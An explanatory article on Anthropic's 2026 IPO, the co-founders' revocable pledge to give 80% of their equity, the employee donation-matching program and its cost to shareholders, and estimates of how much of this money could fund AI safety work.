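# Anthropic equity pledged to charity: the founders' and employees' commitments and AI safety funding

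## Anthropic's stock market listing and the co-founders' pledge to give away 80%

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for its Claude models. Seven people left OpenAI, a rival developer, to found it in January 2021, and all seven still work there: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Benjamin Mann has also been there since the founding, but the company does not count him as a co-founder in its stock market filing, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit,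 according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before an initial public offering (IPO).

Anthropic held its IPO on November 18, 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company priced 980 million shares at $83, above the marketed range of $70 to $78, and raised a record $81.3 billion. At that price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", counting shares that options and convertible debt could still create. The stock began trading on November 19 at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17. By Monday, November 23, it had slipped to $87.64, about 5.6% above the offer price.

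Most existing owners are under a lock-up, a period after the IPO in which they may not sell or transfer most of their shares. For the majority, it lasts up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, but it could end sooner, once Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Many employees can neither sell nor give away the bulk of their stock until spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The co-founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, or until some point after third-quarter 2027 results if that comes first, though a portion of their shares becomes eligible for release around day 180.

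Many of the donors use a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity. Donors permanently give up ownership of the assets they contribute and can then only recommend which charities should get money, and when. US law sets no minimum yearly payout for these funds, whereas a private foundation has to distribute roughly 5% of its assets a year. Years can therefore pass between the donation of shares and a working charity receiving any of the money.

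Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of giving that do the most good, has also been part of the company's history. AI risk is one of its main causes, along with global health and animal welfare. The movement's reputation fell when Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its biggest backers, went to prison for cryptocurrency fraud, but Pollard finds its ideas regaining support in the tech circles now becoming wealthy. Kaplan recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a car ride to a fellowship event discussing the idea of "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good".

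Separately from the personal pledges, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on October 18. That came to 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at the November 23 close. The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the $83 IPO price, which would put the first addition near $124.50 a share. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity. Anthropic chose this form so that the fund could either donate to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers displaced by AI. It has ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving. *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (Gamboa, 2026) reported in late October that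 shareholders still had to approve the fund after the IPO. Anthropic has announced no timetable for payments. TechCrunch's estimate of $156 billion for Anthropic's charitable commitments includes this fund, the employees' pledged shares and the company's match on them, but not the co-founders' pledges.

### From forum hearsay to the S-1

Outsiders first heard of the co-founders' pledge second-hand. A commenter on a forum popular with effective altruists, who was trying to estimate future donations from Anthropic staff, relayed a claim, traced to someone at the company, that all the founders had promised 80% of their equity. The commenter added that the promise was apparently not legally binding. Both details match Anthropic's later filing. Others on these forums were less impressed, and one complained that the founders had said nothing about philanthropy in more than three years.

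In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Dario Amodei wrote that the co-founders "have pledged to donate 80% of our wealth". Fortune (2026) also used "wealth" in a June article based on an interview with Daniela Amodei. The S-1 of October 26 refers to equity instead: each co-founder has "pledged to dedicate 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

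Both texts pledge a flat 80%, not "at least" 80%, but the essay applies it to wealth and the S-1 to "personal equity in Anthropic." The two amounts are nearly the same today because the founders' fortunes consist almost entirely of Anthropic stock, but they will diverge once a founder starts selling. The S-1 listed all seven founders as selling stockholders and left the number of shares blank. If one of them sold a tenth of their stake and put the cash into an index fund, the essay's wording would still commit 80% of that cash. Whether the S-1's wording would do so is arguable, because it does not fix the date on which to count the equity. Nobody has suggested that the founders mean to exploit this difference, and the S-1 may use its phrase because securities lawyers could check it against a share register. Anyone auditing the pledge in ten years will still need to know which version applies.

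In the essay, Amodei presents the pledge as one of five responses to mass job loss. He writes that wealthy people have an obligation to help, and regrets that many of them, especially in the tech industry, have come to see philanthropy as fraudulent or useless. He cites the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US government's programme against HIV and AIDS abroad, as counterexamples. He also sees inequality as a political danger. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of US GDP, which today would be some $600 billion, and Elon Musk had already passed that with roughly $700 billion. Amodei can imagine AI producing personal fortunes in the trillions, and he fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", in which a few people in effect control government policy and ordinary citizens have lost the economic leverage that democracy depends on. He considers private philanthropy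 part of the answer, but says a problem of this size will eventually need government intervention, most naturally through progressive taxation.

Neither reason is specific to AI safety. A founder who gave the full 80% to cash transfers, job retraining or HIV treatment would be doing what this part of the essay recommends.

### What 80% comes to

Lichtenberg took the founders' holdings from the ownership table in the S-1, which gives them as of September 30, 2026. They are nearly equal, from 231.8 million shares for McCandlish to 244.2 million for Brown. Together they come to 1.686 billion shares, roughly 10% of the company. At the IPO price:

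1.686 billion shares × $83 = $139.9 billion

$139.9 billion × 0.8 = $111.9 billion

This is the $112 billion that the Associated Press and others have reported, about $16 billion per founder. In January, Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, used a Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder, which implies a total pledge of only about $21 billion.

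| Date | Basis | Seven holdings | 80% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Forbes estimate, as cited by Fore | $25.9 billion | $20.7 billion |
| May–June 2026 | Last private funding round, $58.90 a share | $99.3 billion | $79.4 billion |
| November 18 | IPO price, $83 | $139.9 billion | $111.9 billion |
| November 19 | First day's close, $97.17 | $163.8 billion | $131.0 billion |
| November 23 | Third day's close, $87.64 | $147.7 billion | $118.2 billion |

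The founders did not increase their pledge between January and November, but its value rose with the company's valuation. The Forbes figure was already out of date when Fore cited it, since it did not reflect fundraising talks that reportedly valued Anthropic at $350 billion. The pledge's value can also fall, as it did by nearly $13 billion between the first close and the third.

Each founder's share count includes about 2.2 million stock options, which cost money to exercise, and some 640,000 restricted stock units that are close to vesting. Together these make up a little over 1% of each stake, so adjusting for them makes little difference. Adjusting for sales could matter more, because any shares the founders sold in the IPO are now cash, but the $112 billion figure counts them as stock the founders still hold.

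The founders would give up little comfort by keeping the pledge. At $83 a share, each would have about $4 billion left after giving away 80%, more than Forbes estimated each was worth in January.

### Legal force

Canelakes reports that Anthropic, in its S-1, says the pledges have no legal force, calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of the founders' intentions, and sets no dates, sums or recipients. A charity could not sue a founder who withdrew a pledge, and an investor would struggle to claim deception, since the company had disclosed that possibility in advance. According to Sataua, the founders could give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles.

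The wording is little evidence that the pledge is insincere. Lawyers who draft a prospectus try to stop investors from relying on things that may not happen, and they would probably have described a sincere pledge in the same terms. But the wording does mean that future giving depends largely on the seven co-founders' intentions and circumstances.

A founder can easily make the pledge binding by handing over the shares. Dario Amodei has done this on a small scale. The S-1 lists him as holding 245 million shares, but Lichtenberg notes that 4.6 million of those are in donor-advised funds. Amodei no longer owns these shares, though he still votes them under proxy agreements. They are worth about $380 million at the IPO price. If they count towards the pledge, he has fulfilled a little over 2% of it. Some effective altruists have proposed asking or pressing the founders to make the rest binding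 too. One wanted the seven founders to sell a combined $1 billion of stock and give all the proceeds to named organisations immediately, so that those groups would have time to prepare for more money.

### The founders' vote

Founders of listed companies often keep their stock because votes come with it, but at Anthropic the founders' voting control is separate from their personal shareholdings. Just before the IPO, the company issued a single Class F share to the Founder LLC, whose only members are the seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, and no right to the company's profits or assets. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the other terms. New stock cannot dilute the Class F share. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote it, its votes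 are divided in the same proportions as those of the publicly owned Class A shares. The share ceases to exist once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days.

To stay in the LLC, a co-founder has to keep only 2% of the Class A shares they held at the IPO, or about 4.8 million. A co-founder who gave away 80% would still have around 48 million, ten times the threshold. The charities or funds that received the stock would share the remaining 49.9% of the vote with all other shareholders, so even a single foundation that held all 1.35 billion donated shares could not outvote the founders.

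The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, provides a check on this control by electing a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

This makes the pledge more reliable, since a founder can be generous without losing influence. But Amodei wrote in January that those at the front of the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power". The pledge meets only part of that standard, because it covers only wealth.

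### How earlier billionaire pledges turned out

The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Signers promise to give most of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills, but the promise is not legally binding. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison have signed. Fore reports that critics say most signers have not yet followed through, and that the investor Peter Thiel reportedly encouraged Musk to abandon the pledge.

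That criticism is a little unfair to living signers, who have until death to comply. Those who have died are a better test. Effective altruists discussing Anthropic's founders have cited a figure that only 36% of the original signers who have since died met the 50% commitment. This is a small group, and it would be a mistake to multiply $112 billion by 0.36, because people who gave less than half may still have given a great deal. Still, most of these donors failed to meet a public commitment that was smaller than the founders' 80%.

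Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he sees reason to expect this group to give faster, because people who made their money in AI see both extreme peril and promise in the technology. The same beliefs could also slow their giving. Commenters on the effective altruism forums worry that people at Anthropic will be too busy to decide where the money should go, and that the founders have strong incentives to keep their capital for the race to build advanced AI. One commenter offered to bet on whether the seven would give away even $1 billion before 2030.

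Giving away so much money would also be difficult in practice. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, said that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and does not happen automatically. To give away $112 billion in ten years, the seven founders would have to give about $11 billion a year alongside full-time jobs. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, has directed a little over $8 billion in total since 2014. The founders seem more likely to fulfil the pledge partially or very slowly than to reverse it outright. They could also move the shares into foundations or donor-advised funds fairly quickly and leave the spending for later, which would keep the pledge but delay most of its effect.

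Few gifts are public so far. Apart from Amodei's 4.6 million shares, the main one is a donation that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced on CNBC on November 20. He said at least one co-founder would give in the coming weeks to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children, but no such gift has been reported yet. With the lock-up in force, the money would presumably come from cash or exempt shares. Larger transfers of stock become possible around the middle of May 2027, when the lock-up ends on the first part of the founders' holdings.

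## Employees' donated shares and the company match

About half of Anthropic's employees have committed shares to charity through the company's equity donation program. The program has written terms, whereas the co-founders have announced an intention to give. Anthropic also adds shares of its own to what employees donate. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists a donation-matching contract among the fourteen material contracts that the company filed with its S-1.

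### How a donation works

Anthropic pays its staff partly in equity. An employee who joins the matching program commits a fraction of that equity to charity, up to a cap, and Anthropic adds shares at a fixed ratio. Both sets of shares go into a donor-advised fund. The charity that runs the fund can sell the shares without paying tax and keep the proceeds in the fund. It normally follows the employee's advice on grants if the recipient is eligible.

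The matching shares are Class N common stock. According to Anthropic's S-1, this class has no vote but otherwise carries the same rights as the publicly traded Class A, and it generally converts to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. The match therefore reduces other shareholders' economic stake as soon as Anthropic issues the shares, but it doesn't reduce their voting power until the fund sells them.

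The money must go to tax-exempt charities, which US law bars from supporting political candidates and allows to do only limited lobbying. One employee who pledged half of their equity has since written that this may have been a mistake, because the good done by political giving might have outweighed the match and the tax savings. Some employees have used other money to back candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* counted $401,250 in employee donations by early 2026 to campaigns supporting four politicians.

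### When the commitment becomes irrevocable

Once shares enter the donor-advised fund, an employee can't take them back, even after leaving Anthropic or losing interest in charity, because US tax law allows a deduction only if the donor gives up ownership and control. Voting rights normally transfer with the shares. Dario Amodei's proxies over his donated stock are an exception, and Rijo notes that they are irrevocable.

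A pledge to donate shares is less secure than a completed transfer. Staff could make the pledge when they joined, before most of their equity had vested, so someone who leaves early will have less to give than they pledged. For vested shares, US courts sometimes enforce a promise to a charity, especially if another party has relied on it. A company that had already issued matching shares could argue that it had relied on the pledge. It is unclear whether Anthropic would ever sue a former employee over this.

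Much of the stock that employees pledged may already be in donor-advised funds, which makes those pledges binding, but probably not all of it is. The lock-up still prevents many employees from giving away most of their shares, so some pledged stock has presumably not been transferred. Outsiders who discussed the program on effective altruist forums tended to assume that the shares were already in the funds and that the pledges were therefore binding. Employees are still much more tightly bound than the founders, who can withdraw anything they have not yet transferred.

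### Two sets of terms

In 2022, Anthropic's job adverts offered to match donated equity three for one, on up to half of an employee's grant. By early 2025, the offer had fallen to one for one, on up to a quarter of the grant. People who joined in 2024 or earlier keep the older terms. Canelakes, citing the plan documents filed as Exhibit 10.7 to the S-1, also reports a three-for-one match for longer-serving staff and a one-for-one match for newer staff.

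Take two employees who each hold 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million at the IPO price of $83, and who each give as much as Anthropic will match:

| | Joined in 2024 or earlier | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | 50,000 shares ($4.15 million) | 25,000 shares ($2.08 million) |
| Anthropic adds | 150,000 shares ($12.45 million) | 25,000 shares ($2.08 million) |
| Charity receives | 200,000 shares ($16.6 million) | 50,000 shares ($4.15 million) |
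| Employee keeps | 50,000 shares ($4.15 million) | 75,000 shares ($6.23 million) |

The earlier hire gives twice as much as the later one, but the charitable fund receives four times as much, which is twice the value of the earlier hire's entire grant. The most Anthropic could owe on a grant of 100,000 shares fell even more sharply, from 150,000 shares to 25,000. Anthropic probably changed the terms because of the cost. It was hiring quickly at the time and reportedly raising money at a valuation of around $60 billion, and under the old terms each new grant could require it to issue another 1.5 shares for every share granted.

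### Why employees give shares instead of cash

Besides the match, donating stock directly has a tax advantage. Suppose the earlier hire's 50,000 shares cost them almost nothing. If they sell at $83 a share, nearly the whole $4.15 million is a capital gain. A Californian in the top bracket pays about 37% on that: 20% in federal capital gains tax, a 3.8% federal surtax on investment income and up to 13.3% to the state. The tax is roughly $1.5 million, which leaves $2.6 million to donate.

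If the employee gives the shares instead, nobody pays tax on the gain and the fund gets the full $4.15 million. The employee can also deduct the shares' market value from their taxable income if they have held the shares for more than a year. They could deduct a cash gift too, but only the $2.6 million left after tax.

In any one year, the donor's deductions for appreciated shares can't exceed 30% of their adjusted gross income, though they can carry the unused part forward for five years. To deduct the full $4.15 million over six years, the employee would need about $13.8 million of income in total. Their remaining shares are worth $4.15 million, so unless they have a very large salary, much of the deduction will expire. They get no deduction for the 150,000 matching shares because they never owned them. Tax relief reduces the cost of the gift, but an employee who gives half their stock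 still ends up much poorer than a colleague who gives none.

Tax rules also favoured donor-advised funds over private foundations before the IPO. A donor who gave unlisted shares to a private foundation could deduct only what the shares had cost, which for early employees was close to nothing.

Staff who receive restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares, save less tax by donating. They owe income tax on the shares' value at delivery whether or not they donate them, and donating exempts only the growth after that date.

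### How much employees have pledged

TechCrunch estimated on November 19 that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares, at roughly $95 a share. Canelakes reports both figures. Together they also show how much of the stock is on each set of terms. If *w* is the fraction on the older ones:

$53 billion ÷ $23 billion ≈ 2.3

3*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 2.3, so *w* ≈ 0.65

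About 65% of the pledged stock, or $15 billion, would get the three-for-one match under the older terms, adding $45 billion. The remaining $8 billion would get a one-for-one match under the newer terms, adding $8 billion. Because TechCrunch's totals are rounded, the true percentage getting the three-for-one match could be anywhere from about 62% to 69%, even if the underlying estimate is right.

That fraction refers to stock, not people. Early employees got their grants when Anthropic was worth far less, so they tend to hold more shares than people who joined in 2026. A fairly small group of early staff may therefore direct most of the money. Including the match, pledges on the older terms account for $60 billion of the $76 billion total, or nearly four-fifths.

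The total changes with the stock price. At the IPO price it was worth about $66 billion, about three-fifths of the co-founders' pledge. At the November 23 close it was worth about $70 billion, roughly 11% of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. Much of it is probably irrevocable.

Employees themselves are giving up only about 30% of this money. Anthropic's shareholders provide the other 70%, and the employees choose where it goes.

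### What the match costs shareholders

In October, Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had shown prospective investors a non-cash expense of more than $660 million for donated stock, covering October 2025 to March 2026. The expense is non-cash because the company pays in shares. Anthropic leaves it out of adjusted profit, which excludes costs that a company considers unrepresentative of its business.

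Another figure in circulation for the expense is $540 million for 2025. The two figures are compatible because they cover different periods, which overlap in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all $540 million fell in that quarter, more than $120 million would remain for the first quarter of 2026. If the $540 million was spread evenly across 2025, the first quarter of 2026 would account for more than $525 million. Adding the two figures together would count the last quarter of 2025 twice.

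Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11%, which implies an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion. An expense of $330 million a quarter, the average over the six months that Weinberg covered, would reduce that profit by almost a fifth. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different quarters, but the expense is large enough that an investor would want it in the accounts.

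The expense is also a poor measure of the full cost. At the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, a share was worth about $22, so $660 million would have paid for about 30 million shares. The actual number of shares may be somewhat higher, because prices were lower in late 2025. TechCrunch's estimate implies about 558 million matching shares ($53 billion divided by $95), which is more than ten times as many on most assumptions.

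Accounting rules probably explain much of the gap. A US company records a gift of stock when its promise to give becomes unconditional, using the shares' value on that date. Matches that became unconditional in 2022 would have added very little to Anthropic's recorded expenses. Anthropic will record any that become unconditional in 2027 at the market price, and 100 million shares at $83 would add an expense of $8.3 billion, which investors who have seen only the $660 million may not expect.

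Dilution is a better measure because it doesn't depend on when Anthropic records the gift. The 558 million matching shares equal about 3.3% of the company's fully diluted stock as of June 30, so an investor who would have owned 1% of Anthropic without the match owns about 0.97% with it. The employees' own donated shares cause no further dilution, because Anthropic had already granted them as pay. The company's Public Benefit Fund, at 5%, dilutes shareholders more than the match does, though they can trace it to a single decision by the company.

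An investor can reasonably complain that the company match is a form of pay. Under the older terms, a grant of 100,000 shares to an employee could dilute the other shareholders by 250,000 shares, with the extra 150,000 going to causes those shareholders had no part in choosing. Leaving the expense out of adjusted profit makes the business look more profitable than it is for its owners. Many technology companies also leave out ordinary stock pay, and critics have objected to that for years on the same grounds.

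### The case for the program

The comparison with pay can also count in the program's favour. Shareholders accept dilution from stock grants because the grants attract people the company needs. In its early years Anthropic recruited from a small pool of researchers, many of them sympathetic to effective altruism, and some of them would have valued a dollar for their chosen charity almost as much as a dollar for themselves. For them, the old match made Anthropic's offer worth far more than a rival's grant of the same size. The match cost little while the share price was low, and the staff it helped recruit contributed to the later rise in that price. Nobody can know how many of them would have joined without it, and the weaker terms since 2025 suggest that Anthropic no longer thinks it needs to offer as much.

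People who bought at the IPO have less reason to complain about the dilution than earlier investors do. Anthropic had filed the plan documents more than three weeks before the IPO, so these buyers could factor the dilution into what they paid.

The charitable argument is that people find it easier to give away money before they have it. David Callahan, the editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich show "a tendency toward modest giving or inaction", partly because they are busy. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, pointed to "value drift", the gradual loss of one's early ideals, and said it had already happened to leading figures in the movement. Employees in the program decided how much to pledge when their shares were worth a small fraction of today's price. A 2022 recruit who pledged half their grant may now wish they had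 pledged less, but that would have meant a smaller match, and they can't take back shares already in a fund.

This addresses only part of Callahan's worry, because a busy employee can leave the money in a donor-advised fund indefinitely. The program also offers less to people who decide late. If someone who joined in 2025 decides to give away 80% of their stock, as the founders have promised to, the company matches only the first 25%.

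### Selling shares before the IPO

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and for most of Anthropic's history its staff were rich only on paper. In early February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned a tender offer, in which buyers invite existing holders to sell at a set price. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* (2026) reported that outside investors, not Anthropic, would buy the shares, and that current and former employees with at least a year's service could take part. The offer opened later that month, and for the first time staff could sell up to a combined $6 billion of stock.

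Transformer reported that would-be buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell. Many employees apparently thought the company was worth more than $350 billion, and nine months later it listed at about $1.5 trillion. An employee who sold in February and donated the cash gave a charity roughly a quarter of what the shares were worth in November, and less after tax on the sale. But the charity got the money months earlier, which could matter a great deal to a small organisation that needed to hire.

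Donating unsold stock before the IPO avoided the tax but didn't necessarily produce any cash for grants. Outlook Business mentions only current and former employees as eligible sellers. If nobody else could take part, a donor-advised fund holding Anthropic shares had to keep them, and the employee who donated them could recommend grants only from the account's other assets. The listing has created a market for the shares, but the lock-up covers most existing holders, so many funds will probably also have to wait until spring to sell.

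## How much could reach AI safety work, and when

Philanthropists will give roughly $1.7 billion to AI safety work in 2026, about three times what they gave in 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest hosted by the funding platform Manifund, lists eleven funders whose grants total about $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the entries are guesses from public information, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. A forum post from mid-2026, *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, puts the 2026 total at $1.6 billion, using a slightly stricter definition of AI safety funding.

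More than half of this comes from Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August alone it committed $352 million. Most of its money comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so the field has been growing fast without much help from Anthropic's donors.

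Headlines often conflate the value of the pledged shares, the part meant for AI safety, and the amount granted each year. The co-founders' $112 billion and the employees' $66 billion (with the company match, at the $83 IPO price) are the value of stock pledged to charity in general, with no deadline for spending it. The $1.7 billion is one year's grants to one cause. Comparing the pledges with those grants requires estimating what fraction the donors will direct to AI safety and how quickly they will pay it out, and nobody has published either figure.

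### Forecasts made before the listing

In early 2025, a forum commenter offered an even-odds bet that more than $400 million of Anthropic's equity would go to charity within four years, not counting the match. The commenter had roughly estimated the total at $360 million, or $90 million a year, using a rumoured valuation of $60 billion. They assumed that founders and staff owned 30% of the company, that half of this had vested, that a fifth of them would donate, and that those donors would give a fifth of their equity over the four years. Another commenter thought even this was very optimistic.

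At the IPO price of $83, employees' pledged stock is worth about $20 billion without the match, fifty times the amount forecast in the bet. The shares Dario Amodei has already put into donor-advised funds are worth about $380 million, almost enough to settle the bet on their own. But if "donated" means that a working charity has received the money, the bet is still open.

A March 2026 forum post gave guesses of about $900 billion for Anthropic's value if it listed at the end of the year, and about 30% for the share of donations that would go to causes concerned with the long-term future. It also gave a date for when staff would be giving on at least Coefficient's scale, three to nine months after the listing. The valuation was far too low. The timing still looks reasonable, since that means mid-February to mid-August 2027, and the main lock-up ends by about mid-May. The 30% is harder to use,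 because long-term causes include preventing engineered pandemics as well as AI safety, and the writer called all these numbers wild guesses.

The same writer reported, partly from private information, that donor-advised funds sold some Anthropic stock in the spring tender offer. The rules reportedly capped the funds' sales at $250 million in total, while staff sold about $5 billion for themselves. The writer also believed that employees had so far transferred almost none of the shares they had pledged to the funds. If so, only a little of the pledged money has been available for grants since spring.

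The most widely quoted forecast is $37 billion a year, from Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools of money and assumed that donors would spend a tenth of the total each year:

$220 billion (OpenAI Foundation) + $90 billion (Anthropic founders) + $60 billion (Anthropic employees) = $370 billion

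$370 billion × 0.10 = $37 billion a year

The $37 billion covers every cause, and nearly 60% of the assets behind it belong to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. Anthropic's donors account for $15 billion. Ransohoff assumed that the founders owned 13% of a $900 billion company, but they turned out to own roughly 10% of a $1.5 trillion one. At the IPO price, the two Anthropic pools are worth $178 billion, which would provide $17.8 billion a year at the same 10% spending rate.

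The 10% is a weaker assumption than the valuations. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation held in July 2026, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "not a crazy assumption" but thought a single figure greatly understated the range of outcomes. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, answered that in earlier waves of new wealth the rich gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, $178 billion would yield $1.8 billion to $2.7 billion a year for all causes. Reich's figure probably fits the founders better than the employees, because it describes people who still own their money, and employees can't take back shares already in a fund. Reich also said the forecast could be too low, because people who expect AI to end scarcity within 10 or 20 years have little reason to save their charitable money for afterwards.

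Two forecasts try to estimate funding for AI safety alone. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a scenario model, built in July, that combines funding from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. In the base case, their funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays level until 2035. The founders provide about $3.7 billion of the 2028 total. The model also assumes that the field could use only $0.92 billion well in 2028, so about $20 billion would accumulate unspent by 2032.

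The founders' part of this is now too low by the model's own logic, because Chuzeville valued their pledge at $78 billion. The model's limit on useful spending also looks too low. The model starts from $0.22 billion of AI safety funding in 2025, less than Coefficient alone reports for that year, and funders are already on course to spend well over $0.92 billion in 2026. The model's narrower definition of AI safety may explain some of the difference. Some of the 2026 money may also be poorly spent, as the model would predict.

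*Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* gives a higher figure. It guesses that good AI safety work will eventually receive about 7% of Anthropic's entire value, or more than $100 billion at the IPO price. Part of that would come from outside investors who already fund AI safety, and much of the rest depends on the staff. The post assumes that staff own 24% of the company and have pledged 65% of that, or almost 16% of Anthropic. TechCrunch's later estimate is less than 5% of the company, even with the match.

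The post's guesses about the donors' preferences, used without its guesses about their holdings, imply that about a fifth of both the founders' and the employees' pledged money will go to AI safety work that the author considers good. At the IPO price, that is about $24 billion from the founders and $14 billion from the employees and the match, spread over an unknown number of years.

### An illustrative calculation

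Annual funding can be estimated by multiplying three numbers:

value of the pledged shares × fraction for AI safety × fraction spent each year

The table uses the $83 share price. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and the percentages are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction for AI safety | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Fraction spent each year | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| From employees and the match ($66 billion) | $0.33 billion | $1.3 billion | $4.0 billion |
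| With the co-founders' pledge added ($178 billion) | $0.89 billion | $3.6 billion | $10.7 billion |

The employees' money alone would increase current AI safety funding by about a fifth in the low case and more than triple it in the high case. The amounts added differ by a factor of twelve even though the value of the shares is the same throughout, so a more precise share count would barely narrow the range.

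The 5% is roughly the minimum a private foundation must pay out each year, and the 20% is close to the average Berger cites for donor-advised funds. Reich points out that the industry publishes totals, not figures for each account, so the average can include both people who empty their funds within a few years and people who leave the money there for life. Spending 20% a year would also shrink the pool, so if the share price stayed flat, the payout would fall from $4 billion in the first year to about $1.6 billion in the fifth.

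Several other inputs are unknown: the future share price, how much of the pledged stock employees have transferred, and whether the founders will give at all in the next few years. The calculation also assumes a full year of grants, which 2027 won't have. A safety group planning its 2027 budget should expect little of this money before the summer, and the table could fully apply in 2028 at the earliest.

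### Whether other donors should give now

If a lot of money is coming in 2027 and 2028, smaller donors may do more good by giving before it arrives. Jeff Kaufman, who directs pathogen detection work at the nonprofit SecureBio, raised this point in December 2025. Transformer reported that it started a discussion among effective altruists, which continued into February 2026.

Suppose a charity will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000 to give. Splitting the money evenly between the two years would leave the charity with $1.1 million and then $10.1 million, while donating it all now would leave it with $1.2 million and then $10 million. Moving the second $100,000 forward therefore raises this year's budget by 9% and lowers next year's by only 1%. The earlier money may also help the charity hire and train people who can use the later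 $10 million. Kaufman regretted not having given more to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, before Coefficient began funding it. After reading a similar appeal, one OpenAI shareholder reported selling $200,000 more stock than planned to donate sooner.

One reply was that large funders had the same information and could adjust to it. Coefficient and GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, could spend more money sooner until a dollar did about as much good in one year as in the next, leaving small donors no gap to fill. Coefficient has since moved in that direction. Berger said in July that it wanted to spend faster partly because of the expected AI money. For AI safety, Kaufman's argument is therefore weaker now than when he made it, after a year in which funding for the field has tripled.

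Others doubted that the money would arrive, many of them with FTX in mind. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, promised large grants to effective altruist causes, including AI safety. One commenter recalled that people left their jobs to start safety organisations, but the money disappeared months later, leaving more people competing for the same amount of funding as before. When FTX went bankrupt, some charities also faced demands to return grants.

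Anthropic's donors hold shares in a listed company with real revenue. Kaufman told Transformer that even if AI stocks collapsed, nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned equity. But a charity that hires staff in expectation of a gift would still be in trouble if the gift shrank by 80%. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* adds that such a fall would cut many safety budgets at once, since so much of the new money depends on the shares of two AI companies. Even after a severe crash, the founders would have a lot left to give. If Anthropic were worth $100 billion, 80% of their stakes would be worth about $7.5 billion, more than four years of AI safety funding at the 2026 level.

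The donors may also care more about other causes. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have both publicly pledged to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities, a category that includes malaria prevention as well as AI safety. Employees who let GiveWell choose will fund bed nets and vaccines. CGD, a research group that works on global development, has been arguing to the new donors that proven ways of helping poor countries could absorb tens of billions of dollars. If most of the money goes to health or animal welfare, AI safety will be short of funding in the years after 2026, and a donor who spent their savings on it that year will have nothing left to give.

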